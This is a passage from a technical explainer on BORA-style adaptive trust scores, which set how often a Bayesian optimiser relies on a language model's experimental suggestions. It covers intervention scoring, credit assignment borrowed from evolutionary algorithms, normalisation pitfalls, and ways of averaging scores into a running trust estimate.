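# Adaptive trust scores for a language-model advisor: scoring its suggestions and setting how much to rely on them

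## The problem: an optimiser that can ask a language model for advice

An adaptive trust score is a running estimate of how useful an advisor's recent suggestions have been. Here the advisor is a large language model, and an optimiser updates the score and uses it to set how often it asks the model for advice. An optimiser is software that searches for the best settings of an experiment when every test takes time or money. Chemists, materials scientists and engineers who tune machine-learning systems all run such searches, and many now use a language model in them. The model was trained on a great deal of published science, so its suggestions can save weeks of work. They can also be wrong, and the optimiser can only find out which ones are wrong by running tests.

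Suppose a chemist wants the mixture that produces hydrogen fastest under light, and can run about 100 experiments. There are ten ingredients: a solid photocatalyst (a material that uses light to drive a reaction) and nine liquids, including three dyes, two surfactants, table salt and the amino acid L-cysteine. The equipment dispenses liquids in steps of 0.25 mL and the vial takes 5 mL of liquid, which leaves 98,423,325 possible mixtures, of which 100 experiments would test about one in a million.

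The problem comes from a real laboratory. *A mobile robotic chemist*, by Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, described a robot that ran 688 experiments on it in eight days and found mixtures six times more active than the initial ones. The researchers estimated, according to ChemistryViews, that a person working by hand might need months for a similar search. In *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025) used the same problem, with a limit of 105 experiments, to test BORA, an optimiser that keeps a trust score for a language model. They replaced the laboratory with a statistical model fitted to 1,119 of the original measurements to repeat the search many times.

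### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next test

BORA is built on Bayesian optimisation, the standard method for searches where tests are expensive and few. It starts by fitting a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to a handful of results. For any untested mixture, the model gives a predicted value, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. This uncertainty is small near mixtures the chemist has already tried and large far from them.

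An acquisition function then turns the two numbers into one score per candidate, and the optimiser tests the candidate with the highest score. One common choice simply adds a bonus for uncertainty, for example μ + 2σ. BORA uses another, expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best so far (the highest value measured up to that point), counting every shortfall as zero. Writing f* for the best so far and Z for (μ − f*)/σ, the formula is

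EI = (μ − f*) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. Take a best so far of 10. A safe candidate with a prediction of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.54. A poorly understood candidate with a prediction of only 9 but a standard deviation of 3 scores 0.76, so the optimiser tests that one, even though its predicted value lies below what the chemist already has. The chemist runs the experiment, the optimiser adds the result to its data and refits the Gaussian process, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

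The method starts slowly because the Gaussian process has no data at first. Programs usually choose the first tests at random or with a Latin hypercube, a design that spreads them evenly over the range of each variable. Five such tests in a space of ten variables leave almost all of it unexplored. The optimiser also has no information about what the variables represent. It treats salt and methylene blue as two columns of numbers, so it has to infer from experiments even what any chemistry student could say about them.

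Later on, the search can get stuck. Many objectives have several peaks, and the search may keep refining a modest one while the best value found so far barely improves. Changing the statistical model or the acquisition function may help, but the right choice depends on the problem. *STaSBO* (Yoon and Li, 2026) compared 30 combinations of model and acquisition function on standard test functions. The combination that did best on the five-variable version of one function came 26th on the fifteen-variable version.

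### What the language model adds, and for how long

A language model can use what chemists already know about the ingredients. Given a description of the hydrogen problem, it can propose L-cysteine from the start, because the compound is a known "hole scavenger", an additive that helps a photocatalyst keep its electrical charges apart. There is good evidence that this kind of knowledge speeds up the early part of a search. *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (2025) repeated earlier work on tuning machine-learning models and compared ways of choosing the starting points. Points that a language model chose from a description of the problem gave lower regret (the gap between the best value found and the best possible) than random or evenly spread points, most clearly in the early stages. The fullest description worked best.

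It is less clear whether the advantage lasts for a whole search. *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on five datasets of chemical reactions, with the largest gains where good conditions were rare. It still recommends Bayesian optimisation for continuous variables and unfamiliar chemistry. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven datasets and found that none beat the statistical methods on average. It also varied how much chemistry the prompt contained. Chemical context helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 batches, and on some datasets the context made results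 worse. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that worked best.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different baselines. MacKnight and colleagues used one general-purpose package for Bayesian optimisation, whereas Akke and colleagues mostly used statistical models that other researchers had already tuned to the same datasets. A chemist with a new problem has no such tuned model, so the result for that chemist may fall somewhere between the two.

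Studies agree more closely that the advice gets worse, or at least less valuable, as a search goes on. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 tune the training of a small language model. The first round of proposals raised validation accuracy by 3.9 to 4.5 percentage points and the second by 0.3 to 0.5, then progress stopped. When Cissé and colleagues let a language model run the hydrogen search alone, it too did well early and then stagnated.

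Akke and colleagues attribute this to the models proposing candidates close to those already listed in the prompt and avoiding the uncertain regions where a test would have taught them most. When the researchers removed the list and let the models access the data only through a statistical tool, the models explored much more widely. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, had earlier replaced the true results with randomly shuffled ones, seen no change in performance, and concluded that the models were not learning from the experiments at all. Akke and colleagues object that shuffling the results leaves the list of tested points intact, so a model that stays close to those points would behave in much the same way. Under either explanation, good suggestions in the first batch are only weak evidence that those in the tenth will be good.

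A good early result may not come from the language model's advice. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, examined a tuning system whose first point reached 88.7% accuracy, against 83.7% for random search. That point was a fixed default setting, which the system evaluated before it called any model. The model's proposals added 0.40 percentage points over the budget of 12 evaluations, and when random search was given the same default, the model's lead disappeared by the fifth evaluation. An optimiser that credits its advisor with every early success would have raised its trust in the model because of a result the model did not produce.

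So the optimiser needs a way to decide how much to rely on the advice. Each bad suggestion it tests uses up one of the chemist's 100 experiments, and each good one it never requests may mean running several more. Anyone writing a fixed rule in advance would have to guess when the advice will stop being useful, and that point differs between problems and between models.

### Confidence, usefulness and reliance

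Three quantities are easy to confuse. Stated confidence is the confidence the model outputs for its own suggestion. Measured usefulness is how much the suggestion helps in experiments. Reliance is how much the optimiser acts on the advice, measured by the number of calls it makes to the model or tests it runs on the suggestions.

BORA asks its model to label its confidence in each proposal as high, medium or low. In one hydrogen run that Cissé and colleagues report, the model labelled two of its five opening mixtures "high", and they produced 3.07 and 3.21 micromoles of hydrogen an hour. By the twenty-sixth experiment, the best mixture found produced 18.24. The labels do no harm in BORA because they are only for the user to read and play no part in the search.

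Other designs act on the model's stated confidence. The system in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) asks the model for a promising region and a confidence between 0 and 1, then raises the Gaussian process's average prediction for that region by that many standard deviations. A stated confidence of 0.9 therefore raises the prediction three times as much as one of 0.3, regardless of the model's track record.

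Relying heavily on a language model's stated confidence is risky because it can be badly wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it could probably settle, and state a probability for each. Its probabilities averaged 0.617 over the 87 valid problems, but it settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. The probabilities were still useful for ranking, since a solved problem had received a higher figure than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Discounting every model's probabilities by the same amount would not fix the problem, because the error differs between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident on its multiple-choice questions, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older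 ones.

Measuring usefulness avoids the problem of self-report, but "useful" is ambiguous. An exploratory test can serve its purpose by ruling out a large unexplored region without improving on the best result so far. Yoon and Li record separately whether a test did what the plan intended and whether it improved the objective, while BORA's score depends only on the objective.

An optimiser need not rely heavily on a useful advisor either. BORA, for example, may score its advisor highly and still have no reason to call it while the ordinary search is going well.

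### BORA's loop

The chemist first fills in an "experiment card" that describes the goal, the ingredients and the constraints. The language model uses the card to propose five mixtures, and their test results become the first data for the Gaussian process. Cissé and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which was cheap even at the time and is weak by present standards. From then on, BORA takes one of three actions at each step. It can continue without the language model and test the one point that scores highest on its acquisition function. It can hand over to the language model, which comments on the data so far and proposes its own points. Or it can generate five candidates itself and have the language model pick two of them.

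Two triggers determine the action, and one is the average uncertainty of the Gaussian process. Before the search begins, BORA draws 5,000 random points from the space of possible mixtures. At every step it averages σ over these points and compares the average with the largest σ recorded at any of them so far. The thresholds are 50% and 30% of that largest value, so if it is 4, they are 2 and 1.2. Cissé and colleagues chose the two percentages by trial.

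The other trigger is a plateau, which BORA declares when the best value so far has failed to rise by at least 5% at each of the last *m* steps. The plateau length *m* starts at twice the square root of the number of variables, rounded up, which is seven for the hydrogen problem.

| Plateau? | Average uncertainty, as a share of the largest σ recorded | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Optimiser continues alone |
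| Yes | Below 30% | Optimiser continues alone |
| Yes | 30% to 50% | Model picks 2 of the optimiser's 5 candidates |
| Yes | Above 50% | Model proposes its own points |

The table is based on the idea that outside knowledge helps an optimiser more when its map of the space is poor, but the formulas have some odd consequences. The plateau test checks each step separately, so seven successive gains of 4% count as a plateau, although together they improve the result by 32%. If the best result so far is exactly zero, the test as published cannot detect a plateau at all, and the chemist whose first mixtures all fail outright would get no further advice until something worked. The uncertainty trigger also depends partly on the advisor. In the hydrogen run, Cissé and colleagues saw average uncertainty rise as the model kept intervening, because its proposals ranged more widely than the optimiser's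 own. Rising uncertainty favours handing over to the model again.

In this loop, the trust score directly affects only the plateau length. A rising score shortens the plateau length, so BORA interrupts the ordinary search sooner and calls the model more often, and a falling score lengthens it. Trust therefore governs how often BORA seeks advice, but not which kind. BORA waits longer before calling a model with a very poor record, but if uncertainty is above the upper threshold at that point, it gives that model as much freedom as one with a perfect record. If uncertainty is below the lower threshold, BORA doesn't call the model, even if its record is perfect.

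The builder of such a score must design three steps. First, the optimiser scores each intervention, meaning each occasion on which it tests the advisor's suggestions. BORA gives the top mark to any improvement on the best result so far and a lower mark to everything else. Second, the optimiser combines these scores into one estimate of the advisor's current usefulness. BORA averages the latest three. Third, the optimiser uses that estimate to set how much it relies on the advisor. A builder could equally adjust the share of tests that go to the advisor, or the kind of advice, instead of the length of a plateau.

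## Scoring a single intervention

After each intervention, BORA reduces the results to one number between 0 and 1. It takes the best value among the points it has just tested on the model's advice and subtracts the best so far. If r is that difference and f* is the best so far, the intervention score is

score = 1, if r > 0

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−r/|f*|)), if r ≤ 0.

The second line is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. BORA adds a millionth to |f*| so that it never divides by zero. The model's five opening mixtures get no score because there is no earlier best to compare them with. The record therefore leaves out the stage of the search when the model's knowledge tends to help most.

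Suppose the best mixture so far produces 18.24 micromoles of hydrogen an hour. The score then depends on the best new mixture as follows.

| Best new mixture | Change from the best so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 36.48 | +100% | 1 |
| 18.25 | +0.05% | 1 |
| 18.24 | None | 0.50 |
| 9.30 | −49% | 0.38 |
| 0 | −100% | 0.27 |

A mixture cannot produce a negative amount of hydrogen, so every failure scores between 0.27 and 0.5, while every success scores 1, however small the gain. Scoring this way is close to counting successes, with a small adjustment for how bad each failure was. It also fits awkwardly with BORA's plateau test, which ignores any gain below 5%. A model that raises the best result from 18.24 to 18.25 scores 1, even though BORA still defines the search as being on a plateau.

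The partial credit for near misses favours cautious advice. Small variations on the best known mixture usually give similar results, so a model that proposes only these gets almost 0.5 for each failure and 1 for each slight improvement. A model that tries something quite different risks scoring 0.27. Akke and colleagues found that language models already tend to stay close to the points listed in their prompt, and a score like BORA's does little to discourage this.

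### The same problem in evolutionary algorithms

Researchers in evolutionary algorithms have been designing scores like this since the late 1980s. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and produces new ones with operators, such as changing one solution at random (mutation) or combining two (crossover). Different operators work best on different problems and at different stages of a search, so many programs keep a running score for each operator and use the higher-scoring ones more often. This method is called adaptive operator selection, and the step that turns a result into a score is called credit assignment. As with BORA's language model, the program can judge an operator only by testing what it produces.

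*Directly Related GA Techniques*, a tutorial, describes a scheme that Davis published in 1989. When one of an operator's new solutions beat the best in the population, the operator earned credit in proportion to the gain. The program divided each operator's total credit by the number of solutions that operator had produced. On Davis's test problem, the scheme did slightly worse than a carefully tuned schedule, and in many of the bad runs an operator's share of the work differed greatly from its usual pattern.

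Later designs changed both the reward and the value it is measured against. Sharma, López-Ibáñez and Kazakov (2020), in *Unified Framework for the Adaptive Operator Selection of Discrete Parameters*, list several reference values from the literature, including the solution's parent (the most common choice), the best solution so far and the median of the population. BORA uses the best so far, a standard that nearly every suggestion fails late in a search. A median would keep separating decent suggestions from terrible ones later into the search, but a model could pass by repeating mixtures already known to be good. Fialho, da Costa and colleagues (2008), in *Extreme Value Based Adaptive Operator Selection*, reviewed the earlier work and found no conclusive evidence for any one reference value.

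The reward can be very simple. In *Adaptive Operator Selection Based on Dynamic Thompson Sampling for MOEA/D*, Sun and Li (2020) give an operator a reward of 1 for any improvement and 0 otherwise. Their program also uses a rule much like BORA's formula to decide which parts of a problem deserve more work. The rule divides a part's recent gain by its old value, resets the part's priority to 1 if the ratio exceeds 0.1%, and otherwise cuts the priority by up to 5%. A similar threshold would stop BORA from giving the maximum score for a trivial gain.

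*EPOCH* (2026) brings credit assignment back to language models. A language model writes heuristics, which are programs for solving a family of problems, and the system scores the operators that produce them. The reward is 0.6 times the share of problem instances on which a new heuristic beats the best in the pool, plus 0.25 times the share of working heuristics that beat their best parent on average, plus 0.15 times the share of heuristics that work at all. If an operator beats the pool's best on 2 of 10 instances, all its heuristics work, and half of them beat their best parent, it gets 0.12 + 0.125 + 0.15, or about 0.40. BORA would give 1 for any new record. The weighted reward better reflects the quality of a whole batch, although an operator gets 0.15 just for producing programs that run.

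### What to divide by

Cissé and colleagues divide by the best so far because objectives differ widely in size. This makes the score independent of units. Switching from micromoles to nanomoles, for example, multiplies both r and f* by 1,000 and leaves their ratio unchanged. But adding a constant to both values changes the score, even though the gap between them stays the same. With a best of 2 and a suggestion of 1, the score is 0.38. Adding 100 to both raises it to about 0.50, practically a tie. Subtracting 1.9 from both, giving 0.1 and −0.9, lowers it to 0.00005.

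Shifts like this are common in practice. An engineer tuning a classifier can maximise its accuracy or, equivalently, the negative of its error rate. If the best accuracy so far is 98% and the model's suggestion reaches 88%, BORA's formula gives a score of 0.47. With the negative error rate, the same results become −0.02 and −0.12, and the score is 0.007. The engineer would conclude from the first score that the advisor had narrowly missed, and from the second that it was useless.

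The problem may affect one of BORA's own tests. Cissé and colleagues ran it on the ten-variable Levy function, a standard test function with many peaks, where the model's opening points almost always landed at or near the optimum. The usual form of this function, negated for maximisation, has a maximum of zero. If the best value so far is −0.01, a later suggestion that reaches −1 falls short by 99 times the size of that best value and scores zero to many decimal places. Three failures on the hydrogen problem could never lower the average score below 0.27, whereas three on Levy could lower it almost to zero. Cissé and colleagues describe BORA discarding the model on Levy once it was no longer needed. If they used the usual form of the function, some of the fall in trust would have come from where zero lies on its scale.

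There are at least three other ways to put a result on a common scale.

| Scale | New units | Added constant | Taking logarithms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | Score unchanged | Score changes | Score changes | Depends on where zero lies |
| Range of results so far | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | One extreme result stretches it |
| Predicted spread | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changes | Needs a reliable Gaussian process |
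| Rank among results | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Ignores the size of a gain |

The easiest fix is to divide by the range, the gap between the best and worst results so far. If the worst result in the first example is 0, the range is 2 and the score is 0.38 whatever constant the chemist adds. A single very bad result of −18 would widen the range to 20 and raise the score to 0.49, so the gap between the upper and lower quartiles is a safer choice once there are enough results.

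The predicted spread is the Gaussian process's σ at the suggested point before the test. Dividing by σ accounts for how risky the suggestion was. A shortfall of 1 scores 0.12 where σ is 0.5 and 0.42 where σ is 3, so a miss in an unexplored region lowers the score less than the same miss next to a known point. This offsets the bias towards cautious advice, but it also benefits an advisor that guesses wildly. Early in a search, σ may also be badly wrong.

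Rank-based scoring is most developed in work on operator selection. *Toward Comparison-based Adaptive Operator Selection* argues against using raw gains, because their bounds are unknown in advance and they shrink as a search converges, and proposes two rank-based rewards. In the simpler one, as Sharma and colleagues write it, the program ranks the last W results and gives the result with rank r a weight of D^r × (W − r), where D is a decay factor. A source's reward is its share of the total weight. With W = 5 and D = 0.5, the advisor's share is 0.67 if it produced the best and fourth-best results and the optimiser produced the rest. The share is 0.33 if the advisor produced the second- and third-best instead.

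The proposed methods performed very well on the paper's test problems when they ranked gains, but their performance was only "reasonable" when they ranked the solutions' own values, which makes the score unaffected by any transformation that keeps those values in the same order. Marmion, Dhaenens and colleagues (2011) note in *The Road to VEGAS* that ranks also make operator selection less sensitive to the setting that controls how much it explores. For an optimiser that has to work on a new problem without tuning, this may matter more than a small loss in performance. The shares still need a correction for the number of tests, because a source that produced four of the last five results will usually hold most of the weight.

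### Frequent small gains and rare large ones

Whatever the scale, a score capped at 1 cannot distinguish a small improvement from a large one. For example, one model might improve the best result by 0.1% at every intervention, while another doubles it once in five interventions and otherwise suggests mixtures that score 0.3. After five interventions, the first model has raised the best result by about 0.5% with an average score of 1, while the second has doubled it with an average score of 0.44.

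Fialho and colleagues identified a related problem with average gains. An operator that produces rare, large improvements will probably average zero gain over its first few trials, so the program stops using it before one occurs. They instead reward each operator according to the largest gain in its recent window. They tested this on OneMax, a simple problem in which the program must turn a string of 10,000 zeros into ones. With four operators and 50 new solutions per generation, one version needed 5,476 generations on average, against 7,329 for the best fixed strategy. With one new solution per generation, the averages were 92,700 and 94,928, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either. In a simpler version with two operators, they found no significant advantage over the best fixed strategy in pairwise tests.

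These figures only weakly support using the largest gain in an advisor's score. The comparison was with fixed strategies, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using the largest gain instead of the average. The searches also ran for 5,476 generations of 50 solutions, or about 274,000 evaluations, which is far more than is usual in chemistry. With 100 noisy experiments, one lucky reading could dominate the score for its window. A more modest change is to let the score for a success rise with its size, for example from 0.5 for a negligible gain towards 1 for a gain that is large compared with the spread of earlier results.

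### New records become rarer

The best result so far can only rise, so an advisor whose suggestions stay equally good will succeed less and less often. The simplest case is an advisor that draws points at random. After n random tests, suppose it makes k more. Each of the n + k results is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the new batch contains a new best is

k / (n + k).

With 5 new tests, the chance is 33% after 10 earlier tests and 5% after 100. If failures score 0.4 on average, this advisor's expected intervention score falls from 0.60 to 0.43, even though the advisor has not changed. A real model, unlike a random generator, can improve as it sees more data, but its target also gets harder to beat.

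Evolutionary algorithms show the same effect in operators that do not change. Smith and Fogarty's *Operator and Parameter Adaptation in Genetic Algorithms* describes earlier experiments in which the chance that a new solution beat its parents differed between operators and shifted over time. Fialho and colleagues measured the gains directly on OneMax. Flipping five random bits was the best operator until about 6,580 of the 10,000 bits were correct, flipping three was best until 8,400, and flipping one was best from about 8,600. They call this last stretch a "desert", where hardly any operator improves anything. The five-bit flip works the same way throughout, but by the end it mostly breaks bits that were already correct.

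For this reason, a falling score may mean that the advice is getting worse relative to the alternatives, in which case the optimiser should rely on it less. It may also mean that everything is failing more often, including the optimiser's own choices, which is no reason to change the balance between them. *An Experimental Study of Adaptive Control for Evolutionary Algorithms* (2014) likewise notes that an operator's rewards depend closely on the state of the search. Comparing the advisor's success rate with k/(n + k) would be a crude correction, but it sets too low a standard because the alternative to the model is Bayesian optimisation, not random search.

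The formula also shows how batch size distorts the score. After 20 random tests, a batch of five has a 20% chance of containing a new best, and a batch of two has a 9% chance. BORA scores only the best point in a batch, so an advisor can raise its score by proposing more points, and the four wasted experiments in a successful batch of five don't lower it. One way to correct this is to divide the score by the number of solutions produced, as Davis does. Another is to compare each batch with an equal number of the optimiser's own tests.

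### Luck, shared credit and useful failures

Measurement noise can make a failed suggestion score as a success. Suppose the best result so far is 10, measured accurately, and the model proposes five mixtures that each have a true value of 9. If random error in each new reading has a standard deviation of 1, there is a 58% chance that at least one mixture reads above 10, and BORA would then give the batch full marks. Noise can also lower the advisor's score, because an early reading that is too high sets a record that better mixtures later fail to beat. The tutorial on Davis's scheme warns that the scheme would not apply directly to noisy problems.

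The most reliable remedy is to repeat the apparent winner before scoring it, which takes an extra experiment. Another remedy, which needs no extra experiment, is to refit the Gaussian process and compare its smoothed estimates for the new point and the old best instead of the raw readings. Requiring a minimum gain of one or two times the measurement error would also help, but would exclude some small, real improvements.

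When the model picks two of the optimiser's five candidates, the optimiser deserves part of the credit for a success. If exactly one candidate would beat the best result so far, a model that picks two at random will include it 40% of the time and score 1. BORA adds these scores to the same record as the scores for points that the model proposed itself. Success at picking from a good list can therefore make the next call to the model come sooner, and in that call the model may be allowed to propose its own points. Keeping separate records for the two kinds of intervention would prevent this. A fair test of the model's picks would compare them with the two candidates that the optimiser ranked highest.

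A failed exploratory test may also help the optimiser find the mixture that sets the record, but BORA's formula gives the advisor at most 0.5 for the failure and nothing for the later success. Davis tried to fix this by passing part of each gain back to the solution's parents and earlier ancestors.

Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006), in *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, took the idea further by giving operators credit only through the descendants of the solutions they created. The credit halved with each step back and stopped after six steps. They compared eight adaptive designs and a simple non-adaptive one on ten test functions. They measured success by the average statistical confidence that a design beat its rivals. Crediting descendants raised this confidence by about 18 percentage points at the end of a run.

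Much of that difference arose because two of the four designs without descendant credit could not adapt at all. They looked for outliers in a yes-or-no measure, which never produces any. Among the designs that averaged their credit, the advantage of descendant credit was about 6 points. Fialho and colleagues also cite work in which credit for ancestors made results worse. It seems reasonable to give useful failures some credit, but the evidence does not justify giving them much.

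Bayesian optimisation has no parents and children, so a builder needs another way to trace a success back to earlier tests. Whitacre and colleagues mention using a model of the objective to estimate a solution's later worth without more evaluations, and an optimiser like BORA already has such a model. After a new record, it can refit the Gaussian process without the advisor's earlier points and check whether the winning mixture would still have ranked near the top of its list. If the mixture drops far down, the advisor's failed tests probably helped to find it. This requires no experiments, but it becomes unreliable when many earlier points each contributed a little.

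One could instead reward a new point's potential directly. *Evolvability Metrics in Adaptive Operator Selection*, by Soria-Alcaraz, Ochoa and colleagues, does this for evolutionary operators by measuring the landscape around a solution. In BORA, the nearest equivalent would be to reward the fall in average uncertainty after a test. The calculation would have to hold the Gaussian process's settings fixed, since refitting them can raise uncertainty everywhere. But almost any test in an empty region reduces uncertainty, whether or not there was a good reason to test there, so a large reward for it would favour random suggestions.

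### Scoring against what the optimiser would have gained

Most of these corrections approximate a comparison between the advisor's gain and the gain the optimiser would probably have made with the same number of tests at the same point in the search. The point in the search matters because BORA calls the model only after a plateau. By then, an optimiser that found a better mixture in half of its early tests may have almost no chance of finding one in the next test, so comparing the advisor with the optimiser's average record would be unfair. If the search has already found the best possible mixture, every suggestion will fail, however good the advisor is.

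Before testing the advisor's k points, the optimiser selects the k points it would have tested itself and uses the Gaussian process to simulate perhaps 1,000 sets of results for them, including measurement noise. For each set, it records the gain over the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. It then tests the advisor's points and calculates their gain in the same way. The score is the share of simulated gains that the advisor's gain exceeds, with ties counting half.

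Suppose the advisor's point is tested once, when the best result so far is 10. The optimiser's own candidate has a predicted value of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so it has a 37% chance of an improvement. If the advisor's point reaches 10.5, it beats 69% of the simulated results and scores 0.69. If it fails to improve on 10, it ties with the 63% of simulations in which the optimiser also gains nothing, and scores half of that, 0.32. Later in the search, the optimiser's candidate might have a predicted value of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its chance of an improvement is only 2%. A failure by the advisor then scores 0.49, and a gain of 0.5 scores almost 1.

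A score of 0.5 now means that the advisor did about as well as the optimiser would be expected to do alone, whereas in BORA it has no clear meaning. Failures late in the search barely reduce the score, because the optimiser would almost certainly have failed too. Larger batches don't automatically score higher, because the simulated optimiser gets the same number of tests. If the advisor picks the same two candidates that the optimiser ranked highest, its score averages 0.5 as long as the Gaussian process is accurate. Changing the units or adding a constant doesn't affect the score, provided that the Gaussian process adjusts to the new scale.

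Accuracy is the weak point, however. A search may be stuck because its Gaussian process assigns too low a probability to finding better points elsewhere. The simulated gains will then be too small, making the advisor look better than it is. The opposite error is also likely, because an acquisition function tends to select points whose values the Gaussian process overestimates. Choosing all k points in advance also slightly underestimates the optimiser, which would normally use each test result to choose the next point.

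Real tests can show how large these errors are. When a plateau would normally trigger a call to the model, the optimiser can sometimes toss a coin and, on tails, continue alone for the same number of tests. The optimiser would have chosen these tests anyway, so they are not wasted, but delaying good advice slows the search. A search of 100 experiments may contain only ten such occasions, about five with the model's advice and five without. That is too few to measure a modest difference between advisor and optimiser, but it may be enough to reveal that a Gaussian process keeps predicting gains the optimiser never achieves.

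## Combining recent scores into a running trust score

BORA keeps a list of its intervention scores and uses the average of the latest three as its trust score. The list starts with one made-up entry of 0.9, which Cissé and colleagues chose to reflect an "initially optimistic view" of the language model. While the list has fewer than three entries, BORA averages all of them. The table shows a run in which the advisor fails three times, scoring 0.38 each time, and then succeeds three times.

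| Intervention | New score | Scores in the average | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.90, 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.90, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.38, 0.38, 1 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38, 1, 1 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |

The optimistic prior of 0.9 has half the weight after one intervention, a third after two and none after three. If the third intervention had succeeded, trust would have risen only from 0.55 to 0.59, because the success's score of 1 would have replaced the prior. A success at the fourth intervention raises trust from 0.38 to 0.59. From the third intervention on, each new score changes trust by a third of the difference between it and the score it replaces, so even a failure can raise trust. For example, a near miss that scores 0.48 raises trust by 0.06 when it replaces a bad miss that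 scored 0.30.

For an objective that is never negative, such as the rate of hydrogen production, the trust score depends mainly on how many of the last three interventions succeeded. It is 0.27 to 0.50 with no successes, 0.51 to 0.67 with one, 0.76 to 0.83 with two and 1 with three. The score differs from the success rate because failures earn partial credit. If each failure scores 0.38, an advisor that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.57, and the starting value of 0.9 corresponds to a success rate of 84%.

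### Why the score starts high

If an advisor started with a low score and the optimiser consulted only high-scoring advisors, it would never test that advisor's suggestions, so the score would stay low even if they were good. With a high starting score, the optimiser tries the suggestions and lowers the score if the results are bad.

The same problem arises in multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes three options that pay out 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The learner starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each option and always picks the one with the highest estimate. If it tries the worst option first and wins twice, that option's estimate rises above the others', and the learner may never try them.

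Optimistic starting values prevent this. In a standard example, the true average rewards of ten options are mostly between −2 and 2, but every estimate starts at 5. Whichever option the learner picks gives less reward than expected, so the learner lowers its estimate for that option and moves on to another. It tries every option several times before settling, which reduces its reward early on but increases it later.

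BORA differs because only the advisor has a score. The 0.9 does not make the first call happen earlier either, since that depends on BORA's initial plateau length. The record leaves out the model's opening suggestions, so BORA in effect assumes an 84% success rate for the later stage, when advice tends to lose value.

If the advisor turns out to be useless, this optimism does BORA little harm. After two failures, trust is still 0.55, about the average score of an advisor that succeeds 28% of the time, but a third failure removes the prior completely. At two or three tests per intervention, the three failures use six to nine of the chemist's 100 experiments.

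Stronger optimism can do much more harm. A common alternative to a high starting value is an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each option's average that is large for options with few trials and shrinks as results accumulate. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that learns which 100 of 1,000 items to recommend. Over 20,000 rounds, total regret was 135 with no bonus, fell to 115 with a bonus 5% of the usual size, and rose to 1,223 with the full bonus. The task exaggerates the harm because the learner uses optimistic estimates for 100 items at once.

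One advantage of the bonus over a high starting value is that it slowly grows again while an option goes unused, so the learner eventually retries that option. Once a high starting value has dropped out of the average, it can't lead the learner to retry an advisor that failed early but would be useful later.

### How many scores to average

A trust score based on only three scores can vary widely by chance. An advisor that succeeds 30% of the time has no successes in three tries 34% of the time, one success 44% of the time, and two or three successes 22% of the time. Its trust score could therefore be 0.38, 0.59, or at least 0.79, although the advisor has not changed. If a second advisor succeeds 60% of the time and each advisor gets three tries, the better one has more successes only 65% of the time.

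The standard error of a success rate p measured over W scores is √(p(1 − p)/W). For the 30% advisor, it is 0.26 with three scores and 0.14 with ten. But a run may not produce ten scores. If each plateau lasts seven steps and each intervention takes two or three tests, 100 experiments allow about ten interventions. With 21-step plateaus, the longest BORA allows on the hydrogen problem, there would be about four. Even with seven-step plateaus, a window of ten would fill only as the search ended, and its oldest score would be about 90 experiments old.

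A longer window reduces noise but reacts more slowly to change. If the success rate changes by δ at each intervention, the average over W scores differs from the rate at the next intervention by δ(W + 1)/2. The expected squared error is then approximately

p(1 − p)/W + (δ(W + 1)/2)²,

and it is smallest when W²(W + 1) = 2p(1 − p)/δ². With a success rate of around 30%, the best window is about ten scores if the rate changes by 0.02 per intervention, six if it changes by 0.04 and three if it changes by 0.1. BORA's window therefore suits an advisor that goes from nearly perfect to nearly useless over ten interventions. Most advisors probably change more slowly than that. Cissé and colleagues tested different starting plateau lengths but report no tests of other windows or starting scores, so there is no direct evidence that three and 0.9 are good choices.

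### Exponential forgetting and Beta updating

A sliding window gives full weight to the third most recent score and none to the fourth. Exponential forgetting reduces the weight gradually:

new trust = old trust + a × (new score − old trust).

With a step size a of 0.5, the latest score has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The prior's weight falls from a half after one intervention to an eighth after three. A step size of 2/(W + 1) gives scores the same average age as a window of W, and in the long run the same amount of noise, so 0.5 corresponds to BORA's window of three. Whether to use a window or a step size matters much less than how long the memory is.

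Another approach is to keep a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the advisor's unknown success rate. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β, which act as counts of successes and failures. Each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the mean is α/(α + β). The starting values of α and β form the prior. Their ratio sets the prior's mean, and their sum sets how many interventions the prior counts as.

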